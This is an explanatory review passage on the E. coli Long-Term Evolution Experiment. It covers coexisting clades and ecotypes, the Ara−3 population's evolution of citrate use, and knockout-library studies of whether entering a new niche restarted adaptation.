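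Long coexistence does not by itself prove that the clades had different niches, because two clades that compete for the same food can also coexist for a while if they are nearly equal in fitness. Maddamsetti and colleagues calculate that a type with a 1% advantage needs about 1,300 generations to go from one cell in a hundred to outnumbering its rival a hundred to one, and a type with a 0.1% advantage needs about 13,000. Two clades without separate niches could therefore share a flask for 10,000 generations only if their fitness never differed by more than about 0.1%. The beneficial mutations that have been measured individually in the LTEE typically add between 1% and 10%, so a single one would make the difference too large. Since both clades kept acquiring mutations, something must have kept restoring the balance between them. Li and Barton also consider ecological interactions the likely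 cause.

Li and Barton's study was partly a check on the earlier sorting of mutations into clades, because Good and colleagues' model allowed for only two clades, and Li and Barton did not fix the number in advance. For pairs of mutations, they multiplied the two changes in frequency over the same interval. Mutations in the same clade tend to rise and fall together, which makes the product positive. If one mutation rises from 20% to 40% of cells while another falls from 50% to 40%, the product is negative (0.2 × −0.1), and a run of negative products suggests that the two belong to rival clades.

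The two methods agreed very closely in seven of the twelve populations and gave clearly different results in two others, Ara+1 and Ara+3. In the remaining three, Li and Barton found some structure where the first analysis had found none, though in Ara+4 it was subtle. The clearest of these was Ara−3, the population that evolved the ability to eat citrate, where branches of one dominant lineage competed around generation 42,000 and again in the last 5,000 generations.

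"Nine of twelve" is thus a reasonable summary but not an exact count, since it depends on how large and long-lived a branch must be to qualify. The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than a second experiment would be, because both used the same sequencing data. The methods show which mutations travelled together, but they can't identify a niche. Researchers still have to revive the bacteria and compete the clades against each other to find out whether each one gains when it is rare.

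### When one clade wins

Maddamsetti and colleagues did this for Ara−1, where coexistence eventually failed. They followed 42 mutations through samples taken every 500 generations up to generation 20,000. Two clades, which they called C1 and C2, arose soon after generation 5,000. C1 was clearly in the majority by generation 8,000 and stayed so for most of the next few thousand generations. It then crashed, recovered sharply, crashed again and was extinct by generation 15,000. The clades had coexisted for more than 6,000 generations, whereas mutations before and after this period usually took over the population within a few thousand.

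To find out why this contest lasted so long, the researchers revived a member of each clade from generation 7,500 and mixed the two at ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1, with twelve repeats of each. The clones differed by at least nine mutations, yet neither had a detectable advantage at any ratio, though the test could have missed one of about 1% or less. In the same test with clones from generation 10,000, C2 had an advantage of 5.4% when it made up a tenth of the mixture, 2.9% at half and 0.9% at nine-tenths.

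The interaction had therefore evolved, or at least become much stronger, after the clades separated. It slowed C2's takeover, because C2's advantage shrank as it became more common. If the trend continued beyond the ratios in the experiment, C1 might have persisted at less than 5% of the population. But C1 made up roughly half of the population at generation 10,000, so the one clone from each clade did not represent its clade well. Nobody has identified the two niches. One clade may have been better when glucose was plentiful and the other when it was scarce, or one may have fed on the other's by-products.

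C2 eventually accumulated enough beneficial mutations to outcompete the other lineage at every frequency. Maddamsetti and colleagues describe the episode as a possible failed speciation, and note that today's descendants carry no trace of the lineage that died out. Without frozen samples, nobody would know that Ara−1 had split. Other brief splits may have gone unnoticed in experiments that kept fewer samples.

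In 2015 Frenkel and colleagues reported a similar pattern in laboratory yeast populations, which they called semistable coexistence. Cells that spread out in a thin film evolved from ancestors that grew crowded together at the bottom of their wells. The two types could coexist, but their coexistence could break down as both kept evolving. L and S have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, presumably because their frequency dependence is strong compared with the fitness lead that either type has built up.

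### Longer starvation, a mouse gut and another species

The LTEE's daily cycle of plenty and scarcity helps keep L and S apart. *Complex Ecotype Dynamics Evolve in Response to Fluctuating Resources* describes an experiment that included longer periods of scarcity, in which researchers kept 32 *E. coli* populations in rich broth for 900 days. Half of the populations received fresh broth every day and half only every ten days, and half of each group had defective DNA repair. Ecotypes also coexisted for long periods in the populations that received fresh broth every ten days.

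The researchers transferred a tenth of each culture each time, so the cells needed about 3.3 doublings to grow back. Over 900 days, that makes about 3,000 generations with daily transfers but only about 300 with ten-day transfers, not counting any births that replaced starved cells. Clades that coexisted for hundreds of days may therefore have done so for relatively few generations. The analysis also used a model that assumes two clades exist, so it is better suited to tracing two clades than to proving that there were two.

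A mouse's gut offers *E. coli* many more foods than a flask does, and also more competitors. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed an introduced strain in mice with and without a resident *E. coli* strain. In four mice without a resident strain, the introduced strain split into ecotypes that persisted for more than 6,000 generations. In three mice with a resident strain, a series of beneficial mutations instead swept through the whole introduced population.

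This fits the results from the standing tubes, where a resident in a niche kept newcomers from evolving into it. But the resident strain could also pass genes to the newcomers, which cannot happen in the LTEE, and the sweeps were linked to these transfers. Either the occupied niches or the supply of ready-made genes could explain the difference. The mice with a resident are also a useful comparison for the idea that new niches restart adaptation, because their populations had repeated sweeps, a sign of continuing adaptation, without forming lasting ecotypes.

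Cross-feeding can also accompany slower genetic change. *Unilateral cross-feeding constrains adaptive evolution, even in the producer* compares populations of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* that evolved for 800 generations either alone or with a second species, where only one of the two fed on the other's products. The populations growing alone accumulated more mutations on average and contained more distinct lineages (8.2 per population, compared with 5.2). The partner was a different species from the start, so the result does not directly predict what happens when one population splits, but it is evidence against assuming that a new ecological relationship will speed up evolution in all its participants.

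### Whether fitness rose faster after a split

The LTEE's clades went on evolving for tens of thousands of generations, but this alone does not show the renewed adaptation that the classical view predicts. Most of the evidence consists of mutations, and a split can change the number that researchers count without making any lineage evolve faster. Suppose an undivided population fixes two mutations every thousand generations, meaning that two spread to all its members. If it then splits and each clade goes on fixing two, researchers who sequence the whole population will find four per thousand generations, although each lineage still accumulates them at the old rate.

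The count is also distorted when one of two coexisting lineages dies out. When C1 died out in Ara−1, at least 14 mutations that had built up in C2 over thousands of generations became common to the whole population. A chart of mutations shared by all cells would show a long pause followed by a burst, even if C2 had been adapting steadily.

A restart should instead appear as an upward bend in the fitness curve, and no LTEE study has tied such a bend to a split. Lenski and Travisano searched the first 10,000 generations for a restart and found no compelling case. Their evidence is the oldest but also the best timed, because that period includes the appearance of S in Ara−2 and several thousand generations of coexistence in Ara−1.

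Their measurements could still have missed a small restart, or one confined to the new ecotype. A new ecotype is likely to make its largest gains early, when it is still rare and contributes least to the average.

The shape of the whole fitness curve is further evidence against large restarts. Average fitness in the LTEE closely follows a power law, in which gains keep shrinking but fitness never reaches a ceiling. Lenski and colleagues report that a power law fitted only to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicted later fitness. A simple model of diminishing returns and competing mutations yields this curve without including niches. If lasting splits in most of the populations had each set off a big new round of general improvement, average fitness should have ended up well above the prediction. Averaging could have hidden smaller bursts that occurred at different times in different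 populations.

The later measurements are weak evidence that fitness rose faster than the power law predicted. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, Lenski and colleagues observed a gain of 5.1%, while the power law predicted 3.9%. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 28. Gains were slightly larger in the second half of this period than in the first, but that difference may be due to chance, and the figures for the individual populations show why the average is hard to interpret.

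| Population | Gain, generations 40,000–50,000 | Gain, generations 50,000–60,000 | Gain over the whole period | High mutation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ara+1 | 2.27% | 0.23% | 2.50% | no |
| Ara+2 | 1.92% | 3.35% | 5.27% | no |
| Ara+3 | 3.35% | 1.92% | 5.27% | yes |
| Ara+4 | 0.85% | 5.19% | 6.03% | no |
| Ara+5 | 2.97% | 2.54% | 5.51% | no |
| Ara−1 | 4.64% | 2.92% | 7.56% | yes |
| Ara−4 | 0.59% | 4.14% | 4.72% | yes |
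| Ara−5 | 3.48% | 1.93% | 5.41% | no |
| Ara−6 | 1.65% | 2.05% | 3.71% | no |

Four populations gained more fitness in the second half and five gained less. Ara−6 is one of the clearest cases of lasting coexistence, since both genetic analyses found nearly the same two clades. It gained 3.7%, while the other five populations with normal mutation rates gained an average of 4.9%. Its gain was slightly larger in the second half, but the difference was too small to distinguish from measurement error.

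The largest increase was in Ara+4, from less than 1% to more than 5%. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this rise, given the spread of the repeated measurements, although the largest of nine changes would stand out in any case. Ara+4 is also one of the three populations in which Good and colleagues found no lasting clades, and Li and Barton detected only subtle structure. An LTEE population can apparently adapt faster for 10,000 generations without a known split, perhaps because an unusually beneficial mutation arose by chance. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the new niche caused a similar rise in a divided population.

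Slow progress in Ara−6 is not good evidence against the restart idea either. A lineage should make its largest gains soon after it enters a new niche, so tests that begin at generation 40,000 would come too late to catch them if the split was already old. L and S, for example, had been apart for 34,000 generations by then. Mutation rates also complicate the comparison. Ara−1 improved most, but it had lost its second clade long before and later evolved a high mutation rate, which tends to raise fitness gains somewhat.

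The standard test is also poorly suited to divided populations. Lenski and colleagues mixed a sample of each whole population with a single clone from Ara−5 and let them compete for three days. For a divided population, the result combines the performance of two ecotypes, and it may depend on how common each one is and on what the Ara−5 clone releases into the flask. The choice of competitor seems to have mattered little for the nine populations as a group. Their measured fitness at generation 60,000 correlated strongly (0.82) with predictions based on earlier competitions against the ancestor. But a single measurement of a whole population can't show whether one ecotype is improving quickly while the other isn't improving at all.

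The table omits three populations, some of which would have been among the most informative. Lenski and colleagues left out the citrate-eating Ara−3, as well as Ara−2 and Ara+6, whose colonies they could no longer count reliably. The late fitness measurements therefore exclude L and S, the pair whose niches biologists understand best. To learn whether entering a new niche gave S a fresh supply of large improvements, researchers had to study the two ecotypes separately, and they later did so with libraries of mutants.

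## A new food source: the E. coli population that learned to use citrate

Ara−3, one of the populations missing from the late fitness measurements, is the LTEE's clearest case of a lineage entering a new niche after its adaptation had slowed. After more than 30,000 generations on glucose, some of its cells began to live on citrate, which had been in every flask from the first day.

### Why the citrate was there, and why nothing ate it

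Each litre of the medium contains 139 micromoles of glucose and 1,700 micromoles of citrate. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate holds about twelve times as much carbon. The citrate keeps iron dissolved so that the cells can absorb it, but far less would be enough. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the large amount to the bacteriologist Bernard Davis, who found in the 1940s that citrate helped penicillin kill growing bacteria in a method for isolating mutants. Other laboratories adopted Davis's recipe for other uses without reducing the citrate.

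*E. coli* already has most of what it needs to live on citrate. Its cells process citrate in their ordinary metabolism, and they carry a gene, *citT*, for a transporter protein that can bring citrate into the cell. But this gene is switched off when oxygen is present, as it is in the LTEE's shaken flasks. Mutants that can grow on citrate in oxygen are so rare that microbiologists use the inability to do so to help identify the species. Before the LTEE, they had reported only one such spontaneous mutant, in 1982.

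On 25 January 2003, while transferring the cultures, Tim Cooper noticed that the Ara−3 flask was much cloudier than the others. This had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new culture had turned cloudy too, and its cloudiness peaked at about ten times that of the other flasks. None of the colonies tested from the 8 April sample could grow on citrate, but between 70% and 97% of those from the following days could. The cells carried mutations in two genes that distinguish Ara−3 from the other eleven populations, so they were not contaminants.

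### Three steps to a new food

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced 29 clones from different points in the population's history to reconstruct how citrate use evolved. They divide the change into three steps. First, mutations made citrate use possible (potentiation), then another mutation produced it in a weak form (actualization), and later ones made it effective (refinement).

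The middle step is the best understood. A mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT*, leaving the two copies side by side. This put one copy of *citT* under the control of a neighbouring gene's promoter, a piece of DNA that switches on the genes after it. That promoter works in oxygen, so the mutation made an existing transporter available in new conditions rather than creating a new one.

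At first the cells gained very little. The oldest known citrate user dates from generation 31,500. When the researchers put a single copy of the new arrangement into a cell from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate, its descendants took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing again, far longer than the LTEE's daily cycle allows, and then grew poorly and erratically. Even so, the altered strain had a 1.0% advantage over its parent.

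By generation 33,000, some cells used citrate well. Their genomes contained more copies of the new arrangement, as many as nine in one case. When Blount and colleagues added the arrangement to cells on a small ring of DNA that bacteria keep in many copies, the cells switched quickly from glucose to citrate and grew much like a citrate user from generation 33,000. The extra copies could therefore explain the population's sudden growth. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) attribute the growth mainly to a mutation that activates a second transporter, DctA. CitT can import citrate only by exporting related compounds such as succinate, and DctA brings these back into the cell. Both changes improve growth on citrate, and under either explanation the duplication alone was too weak to cause the population's sudden growth.

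### Rerunning the experiment from frozen samples

The duplication might have taken so long because it was extremely rare, though possible at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations. In experiments published in 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski revived 270 clones from different generations and let them evolve again. They obtained 17 new citrate users from 13 of the clones, and all 13 dated from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no new citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations.

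These counts imply that the ancestor mutates to use citrate in fewer than about 3.6 of every ten trillion cell divisions. A flask produces roughly 500 million new cells a day, so even at that upper limit, one flask would produce a citrate user only once in 15 years, and twelve flasks together would produce one every 15 months. The first successful citrate user took about 13 years of daily transfers to appear, so either the true rate was much lower or earlier citrate users arose and died out.

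The replays also showed that the chance of evolving citrate use had risen in stages. By generation 20,000, Ara−3 had split into at least three clades. In the clade that later gave rise to citrate use, eight of the 37 clones tested produced new citrate users, compared with only four of 152 in the other two clades. One mutation that raised this chance probably occurred before the clades separated, and another probably occurred afterwards in the successful clade.

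Earlier mutations could have made the DNA rearrangement more likely or more useful. The evidence favours the second explanation. Blount and colleagues examined 19 citrate users from the replays, which had activated *citT* in many ways. Eight had duplications, no two with the same boundaries, and in six others a mobile piece of DNA had inserted itself near the gene. If potentiation had prepared the genome for one rearrangement, the mutants should have been more alike. The researchers also gave many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to a cell from each clade. All could then grow on citrate, but only the cell from the successful clade did so quickly and reliably.

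Leon and colleagues refined this test by inserting a single active copy of *citT*, as in the first citrate users, and measuring its effect on fitness. It raised fitness by about 1.7% in the ancestor and other early cells, but lowered it by 5.4% in typical cells of the relevant lineage from generations 10,000 to 20,000. By generations 25,000 to 27,000 it made almost no difference, and from generation 29,000 it raised fitness by 2.4%. The harmful effect in the middle period probably reflects changes in how the cells processed glucose and acetate, though the researchers have not identified all the mutations responsible.

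Early in the LTEE, a 1.7% advantage would have been too small for the first citrate users to survive long enough to improve, because cells with much more beneficial mutations for growth on glucose would have displaced them. By generation 29,000, adaptation to glucose had slowed so much that a 2.4% advantage was larger than that of a typical successful mutation. In this population, the slowdown helped to open the new niche. Buckling and colleagues found the reverse in *P. fluorescens*, but Ara−3 experienced both effects, since adaptation to glucose had earlier made the first step towards citrate use harmful for some 10,000 generations.

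### Whether adaptation sped up

The clearest sign of the change was a several-fold increase in population size, because citrate users could keep growing after the glucose ran out. But a larger population does not necessarily mean faster adaptation. If a single mutation had doubled the food supply and no further improvements had followed, the population would have grown, but fitness would have reached a new plateau at once.

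Growth on citrate then improved markedly between generations 31,500 and 33,000, which took less than eight months of transfers. Soon afterwards, the citrate users went from a tiny minority to the majority. Barrick and Lenski (2013), in *Genome dynamics during experimental evolution*, use this kind of episode to distinguish innovation from optimization. Optimization improves an existing way of life, with diminishing returns, while an innovation opens a new niche and can start another round of adaptation.

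This is good evidence of renewed adaptation to citrate, but it does not show that fitness began to rise faster, because the late competitions did not include Ara−3. Mutation counts cannot show this either. By generation 36,000 the citrate users had acquired a defect in DNA repair, which by itself made them accumulate mutations much faster, and their larger population also produced more mutations each day. Any acceleration would therefore have come partly from more cells and more copying errors, not entirely from new improvements in the niche.

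### The cells that could not use citrate

The citrate users did not take over completely because they were slower to start growing after each transfer, which left some of the glucose to the non-users. The citrate users also released succinate, fumarate and malate as they took in citrate. Both groups evolved to grow better on these compounds, so the innovation gave the non-users something new to adapt to as well. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, conclude that the flask went from one limiting food to at least five.

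The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, until the non-users died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, expected that the citrate users had evolved to exclude the non-users, much as one clade eventually displaced the other in Ara−1. They started 20 cultures from the last sample before the extinction and 20 from generation 40,000, and the non-users survived in all 40 for the full 500 generations of the experiment.

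The researchers also reintroduced a non-user from generation 43,000 to citrate users from before and after the extinction. When mixed with single clones of citrate users, the non-user multiplied roughly a thousandfold within a week, starting from about 3,000 cells per millilitre. It could still invade the whole population from generation 50,000, so the citrate users had not excluded it.

Chance loss during the daily transfers doesn't explain the extinction either. The flask held more than ten million non-users, and each transfer carried over a hundredth of the culture, so the chance of transferring none of them was effectively zero. Turner and colleagues suggest that a laboratory accident, such as soap left in a flask or a fault in the water supply, killed the non-users, which were more vulnerable as the smaller group. At generation 50,000 the reintroduced non-users reached only about a tenth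 of their earlier density, which suggests that some citrate users had begun to exploit the vacant niche. To see what would have happened without the extinction, the laboratory now maintains a thirteenth population in which the non-users survived.

### Moving to citrate alone

The citrate users in Ara−3 still had glucose every day. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) took the glucose away in an experiment described in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. They isolated three citrate users from generation 33,000 and made a version of each with the other colour marker. They used these six strains to found 12 populations in a medium with citrate as the only food and 12 controls in the usual medium, and let all 24 evolve for 2,500 generations. The founders grew so badly on citrate alone that the researchers waited 72 hours before the first transfer and 48 hours between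 the next few, then switched to the usual daily schedule.

By the end, all 12 populations in the citrate-only medium grew faster on citrate and began growing sooner after a transfer, but their growth on glucose had changed little. Clones from these populations had an average of 19.5 new mutations, compared with 13.7 in the controls. They averaged 3.1 point mutations that change a protein, compared with 1.1 in the controls, while point mutations that leave the protein unchanged were almost equally rare in both groups, which suggests stronger selection in the citrate-only medium. In nine of the 12 citrate-only genomes, the same type of mobile DNA had inserted itself at exactly the same position in front of a stress-related gene.

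In competitions in the citrate-only medium, eight of the 12 populations that had evolved there were fitter on average than their ancestors, but repeated tests varied so much that only two of the gains were convincing. Two of the individual clones tested were clearly less fit than their own ancestors in the medium where they had evolved. The researchers suspect that some cells had come to depend on substances released by their neighbours or by dead cells, which would make them poor competitors on their own.

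The move to citrate left a lot of room for improvement. Three of the citrate-only lineages had 28 to 59 copies of a DNA region containing *maeA*, a gene for an enzyme involved in citrate metabolism. When researchers increased the gene's activity in two of the founding strains, fitness in the citrate-only medium rose by about 28%. That is far more than a typical beneficial mutation adds in the LTEE, although the engineered cells did not have to copy a large stretch of extra DNA, which reduces fitness. Most of the populations did not evolve extra copies of *maeA* in 2,500 generations, so a lineage can spend a long time in a new niche without acquiring even a very large improvement.

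Many cells also died, even in later generations. Using a dye that distinguishes living from dead cells, Blount and colleagues found that after a day in the usual medium, about 11% of cells were dead in the LTEE's ancestor, 30% in a citrate user from generation 33,000, and 40% in one from generation 50,000. In the citrate-only medium, 33% of the generation-33,000 clone's cells were dead, compared with 53% for a descendant that had evolved there for 2,500 generations. Reviewers of *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* pointed out that these figures come from only five clones. They also noted that cells die faster once they have stopped growing, and that evolved clones that start growing sooner may have spent longer in that state before the researchers counted them.

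The experiment is evidence of a restart in growth on citrate and in the pace of genetic change, but it doesn't clearly show one in competitive fitness. It may also understate the effect of a complete move to a new food source, because the founders came from a lineage that had already used citrate for about 1,500 generations and had made some of the easiest improvements before the experiment began.

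### How rare was it?

Some microbiologists dispute that citrate use is a rare innovation. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, kept several *E. coli* strains in media with citrate and either no other food or only a little glucose or glycerol. Some cultures ran without transfers, and others received fresh medium once a week. The researchers obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and refinement took no more than 100. The LTEE's ancestor produced citrate users within 63 days, in one case with the same concentrations of glucose and citrate as in the LTEE. A strain without *citT* never evolved citrate use.

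Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long wait in the LTEE was an artifact of the experiment's conditions, that the bacteria had evolved no new gene function, and that the event probably did not mark the origin of a new species. Their genetic findings largely agree with those from Ara−3, where the decisive mutation also activated an existing gene, but researchers disagree about what made the event rare.

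Leon and colleagues, who include Lenski's long-time collaborator Jeffrey Barrick, reply that cells left for days with only citrate gain enormously from even a weak ability to use it, because their rivals cannot grow at all. A long delay before growth hardly matters when the next transfer is a week away. In the LTEE, cells go without glucose for only 16 to 18 hours at a time, and a citrate user must compete every day with cells that are better at using glucose. The earlier mutations that mattered in Ara−3 would make little difference under such long starvation.

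Both results can be right because they measure different waiting times. Citrate use evolves quickly in the direct-selection experiments, where the old niche no longer supports growth, but it can take a long time in the LTEE, where the old niche still does. The wait depended on whether the first, weak step towards using citrate increased fitness more than the other improvements available at the time. It did not depend on the amount of unused citrate, since the flasks always contained both foods.

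The other eleven populations had the same citrate available but had not evolved to use it by generation 70,000. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that no further case has appeared in the roughly 20 years since the first. That is one such innovation in roughly 800,000 generations, counting the eleven populations up to generation 70,000 and Ara−3 until it evolved to use citrate. A single event cannot give a reliable rate, but its rarity shows that a population on a plateau will not necessarily enter a large open niche.

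The rewards in Ara−3 were also unusually large. Citrate offered twelve times as much carbon as the existing food, and no other type was using it. The *P. fluorescens* experiments suggest that an established competitor could have kept a weak newcomer from spreading, and the first citrate users were very weak. Ara−3 therefore supports the claim that a new niche can bring substantial new gains to a lineage whose adaptation has slowed. It is poor evidence for how large those gains would be in a small or occupied niche, like most of the niches open to the LTEE's other populations.

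## Tests on revived strains: which improvements each ecotype still had open to it

The citrate users had a lot of room for improvement when they entered their niche, but nobody measured how much faster their fitness rose. Nobody measured this for L and S, the glucose and acetate specialists of population Ara−2, either. Instead, researchers later revived frozen cells, made thousands of different mutants of each type and measured which mutations helped.

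An organism's distribution of fitness effects is the spread of benefits and harms among the mutations open to it at a given moment. A lineage should adapt faster when more of these mutations are beneficial or their benefits are larger. If entering a new niche restarts adaptation, the newcomers should therefore have more beneficial mutations available, or ones with larger benefits, than their relatives in the old niche.

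### Breaking the genes of the ancestor, L and S

*Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* used one L cell line and one S cell line from generation 6,500, less than 500 generations after the split, along with the ancestor of the whole LTEE. Researchers mutated all three with a transposon, a piece of DNA that inserts itself at many places in a genome and usually disables any gene it lands in. Each insertion carried its own barcode, a short DNA sequence that the researchers could count by sequencing. This produced three libraries of mutants, each covering nearly all the genes the cell can live without. A typical gene had about 20 separate insertions, so no result depended on a single unusual mutant.

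The researchers grew the libraries under LTEE conditions for four days, or about 27 generations, and tracked the barcodes to measure how fast each mutant increased or decreased relative to unmutated cells. A mutant with a 1% advantage per generation would increase by about 30% relative to those cells over the four days.

The ancestor's library grew alone. The L and S libraries grew together, with enough unmutated L added to bring the mixture close to these strains' natural balance of 15% to 20% S. Since both sets of mutants lived in the same broth, any difference between them had to come from their genes.

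The ancestor could benefit far more from losing a gene than either ecotype could, and S could benefit more than L. The researchers suggest that S may have been starting to exploit an underused niche, so it had more room to improve. L had inherited the glucose niche, to which the population had presumably been adapting for about 6,000 generations.

This is the most direct evidence from the LTEE that a new niche can enlarge the supply of improvements, and it suggests that adaptation partly restarted. S had more to gain than L did, but much less than the ancestor had. Many of the improvements from before the split probably help in both niches, since L and S go through the same daily cycle in the same flask. A lineage that changes its niche may therefore adapt faster for a while without regaining all the room for improvement its ancestor had.

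If the split restarted adaptation, S would have more to gain after it than its parents had just before. The researchers made no library of cells from just before the split, so the comparison has to use L in place of the parents. Earlier genetic work suggested that S descended from a cell resembling L, which makes L a reasonable substitute. But when the researchers compared the effects of all the knockouts across several environments, S generally resembled the ancestor more than it resembled L.

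### When S had more to gain

S had larger improvements open to it than L only under some conditions. When the two ecotypes grew separately, the improvements open to each were similar in size, and during rapid growth on glucose, L had access to larger ones than S. The extra room for improvement in S seems to depend on the presence of L, which releases acetate.

Rarity could also explain part of the difference. Both beneficial and harmful mutations tended to have larger effects in whichever ecotype was in the minority, which was S at the natural balance. In cultures where S made up more than 95% of the cells, L's mutations had larger effects than at the natural balance. A lineage that has just entered a niche is usually rare, so some of its apparent potential for improvement may disappear as it spreads, even before it acquires any beneficial mutations.

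In both ecotypes, beneficial mutations had their largest effects when acetate was the only food. The ancestor grew at about 0.08 per hour in these cultures, L at 0.12 and S at 0.18. S therefore doubled in just under four hours, compared with almost nine for the ancestor, and still had much to gain. But the cultures contained far more acetate than an LTEE flask ever does, and the researchers kept the cells growing continuously. The improvements possible on acetate in these cultures may therefore differ from those that selection favoured in the flask.

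The later history of S suggests that they do differ. Genes whose loss helped S on acetate were less likely to mutate in later generations than genes whose loss made no difference. By generation 40,000, however, many of the genes whose loss helped had become less active in S, so it may have adapted to acetate through mutations elsewhere in the genome. The evidence is hard to interpret because Ara−2's mutation rate had risen to about 100 times the ancestor's before the split, so many of the mutations that spread were probably not useful.

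Using knockout libraries also limits the comparison, because they cannot include mutations that refine a gene's function or a duplication like the one that first let Ara−3 use citrate. If well-adapted cells depend more on such changes than poorly adapted cells do, the libraries will make L and S look closer to exhausting their improvements than they were. The measurements also come from one population at one time, soon after its split, so they do not show how long S kept its lead over L.

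### A supply that shrinks and changes

*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that tracked the supply of beneficial mutations over a much longer period. It combined the work of two teams that had independently made transposon libraries from LTEE strains. One team compared the ancestor with a clone from each of the twelve populations at generation 50,000. In the ancestor, 0.9% of mutations gave an advantage of more than 3%, compared with 0.5% in the evolved clones.

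The other team looked more closely at the early generations of Ara+2. It divided each gene into five segments and measured the insertions in each segment separately. This method detected more of the small benefits, so it gave higher percentages.

| Ara+2 | Approximate fitness gain over the ancestor | Beneficial insertions | Harmful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | none | 6.8% | 20.5% |
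| Generation 2,000 | 25% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| Generation 15,000 | 50% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

More than two-thirds of the decline in beneficial insertions came in the first 2,000 generations, while the share of harmful ones hardly changed. Ara−1 gave very similar results. The sizes of the benefits followed an exponential distribution in the evolved strains but not in the ancestor. In such a distribution, the number of mutations falls by the same proportion with each equal step up in benefit. For example, if 100 mutations give a benefit of at least 1% and 50 give at least 2%, then 25 give at least 3%. Theory predicts this pattern for a population that is already well adapted.

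The supply of beneficial mutations changed as it shrank. Of the mutations that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped at generation 2,000, while 76.9% had become neutral and 17.2% harmful. About nine-tenths of the mutations that helped at generation 2,000 would have been useless or harmful to the ancestor. Couce and colleagues conclude that new kinds of beneficial mutation continually replace those that lose their value, which helps to explain why fitness in the LTEE has never stopped rising.

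They explain the losses by noting that several genes often serve the same process. If the cell does better without that process, disabling any one of these genes brings the benefit, and disabling a second adds nothing. New opportunities arise because each mutation changes how the rest of the cell works, so a gene the cell once needed may become a burden.

Because of this turnover, the appearance of new beneficial mutations in S is poor evidence that its new niche restarted adaptation. Disabling either of two genes, *trkH* and *ybbN*, helped S but not L or the ancestor, but Ara+2 gained new beneficial mutations just as readily without a lasting split in the period studied. The better evidence for a restart is that S had larger benefits available than L in the same flask.

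Couce and colleagues could not determine whether that difference lasted, because they had to exclude Ara−2 from the comparison at generation 50,000. A few of its insertion mutants multiplied so fast that they outnumbered the others and distorted the measurements. They chose Ara+2 and Ara−1 for the early work partly because neither had split into stably coexisting lineages by generation 15,000. That is less clear for Ara−1, where Maddamsetti and colleagues had found two clades coexisting for more than 6,000 of those generations. In populations that did have lasting clades at generation 50,000, a single clone can represent only one of them. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens without a new niche, but it does not test the effect of adding one.

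The knockout libraries also capture a larger share of the improvements open to the ancestor than of those open to its distant descendants. Mutations that probably destroyed a gene's function made up more than half of the early adaptive mutations in the LTEE but only about a quarter over the long run.

A complete list of beneficial mutations would not be enough to predict the speed of adaptation, because a mutation must first occur and then escape chance loss while it is rare. Couce and colleagues compared their libraries with the mutations that spread in the twelve populations. How often a gene's mutations spread correlated only weakly with their benefit to the ancestor (0.26) and much more strongly with the size of the gene's target for mutation (0.71). When many beneficial mutations compete at once, those that arise more often are likely to start spreading sooner.

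The risk of losing a beneficial mutation by chance also differs between populations. In *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations* (2026), Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek tracked barcoded cells from the LTEE populations Ara−2 and Ara+2. After about generation 2,000, random differences in how many descendants a cell leaves became 1.5 to 5 times stronger in Ara−2. A mutation with the same benefit is roughly half as likely to establish there as in Ara+2. A lineage in Ara−2 could therefore have better mutations available than one in Ara+2 and still adapt no faster.

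### Taking one ecotype away

The library experiments measured what each ecotype could gain with the other present or when grown alone for a few days. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023) let S evolve without L. They started 12 cultures from a single S clone of generation 6,500 and kept them in the LTEE's glucose medium for nine days, or about 60 generations. In two cultures, some cells began to form large colonies. Genetic tests ruled out contamination, and the cells' descendants kept forming large colonies for at least another 30 generations. The researchers named the new type SB, with B for "big".

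Ascensao and colleagues repeated the test with S clones from generations 17,000 and 40,000, using 24 cultures of each, and found no large colonies. Long specialisation may have made a new split harder, as Buckling and colleagues found in *P. fluorescens*, but there were too few cultures to tell. If all 60 cultures had been equally likely to produce SB, the two that did would both have been among the 12 from the earliest generation by chance about one time in 27. The researchers suggest that the change may be so rare that more cultures are needed to see it.

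The later S clones could still produce the new type, SB. In a rich broth, SB appeared within one to three days in nearly all the S cultures from all three generations. SB grows better than S in this broth, so even a few SB cells soon become common enough to notice. The finding that communities more than 30,000 generations apart split again in similar ways depends on the results in rich broth, because in the medium where L and S had evolved, only the earliest S clone split again.

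To find out whether SB had its own niche, the researchers mixed it with its parent S at high and low frequencies. Every SB clone did better when rare than when common. Many could invade S when rare but declined when common, so they could coexist with S. A few had almost no advantage, or a disadvantage, even when rare, so it was unclear whether they could persist. SB's fitness against L also depended on its frequency, and at least some SB clones seemed able to invade a population of only S or only L.

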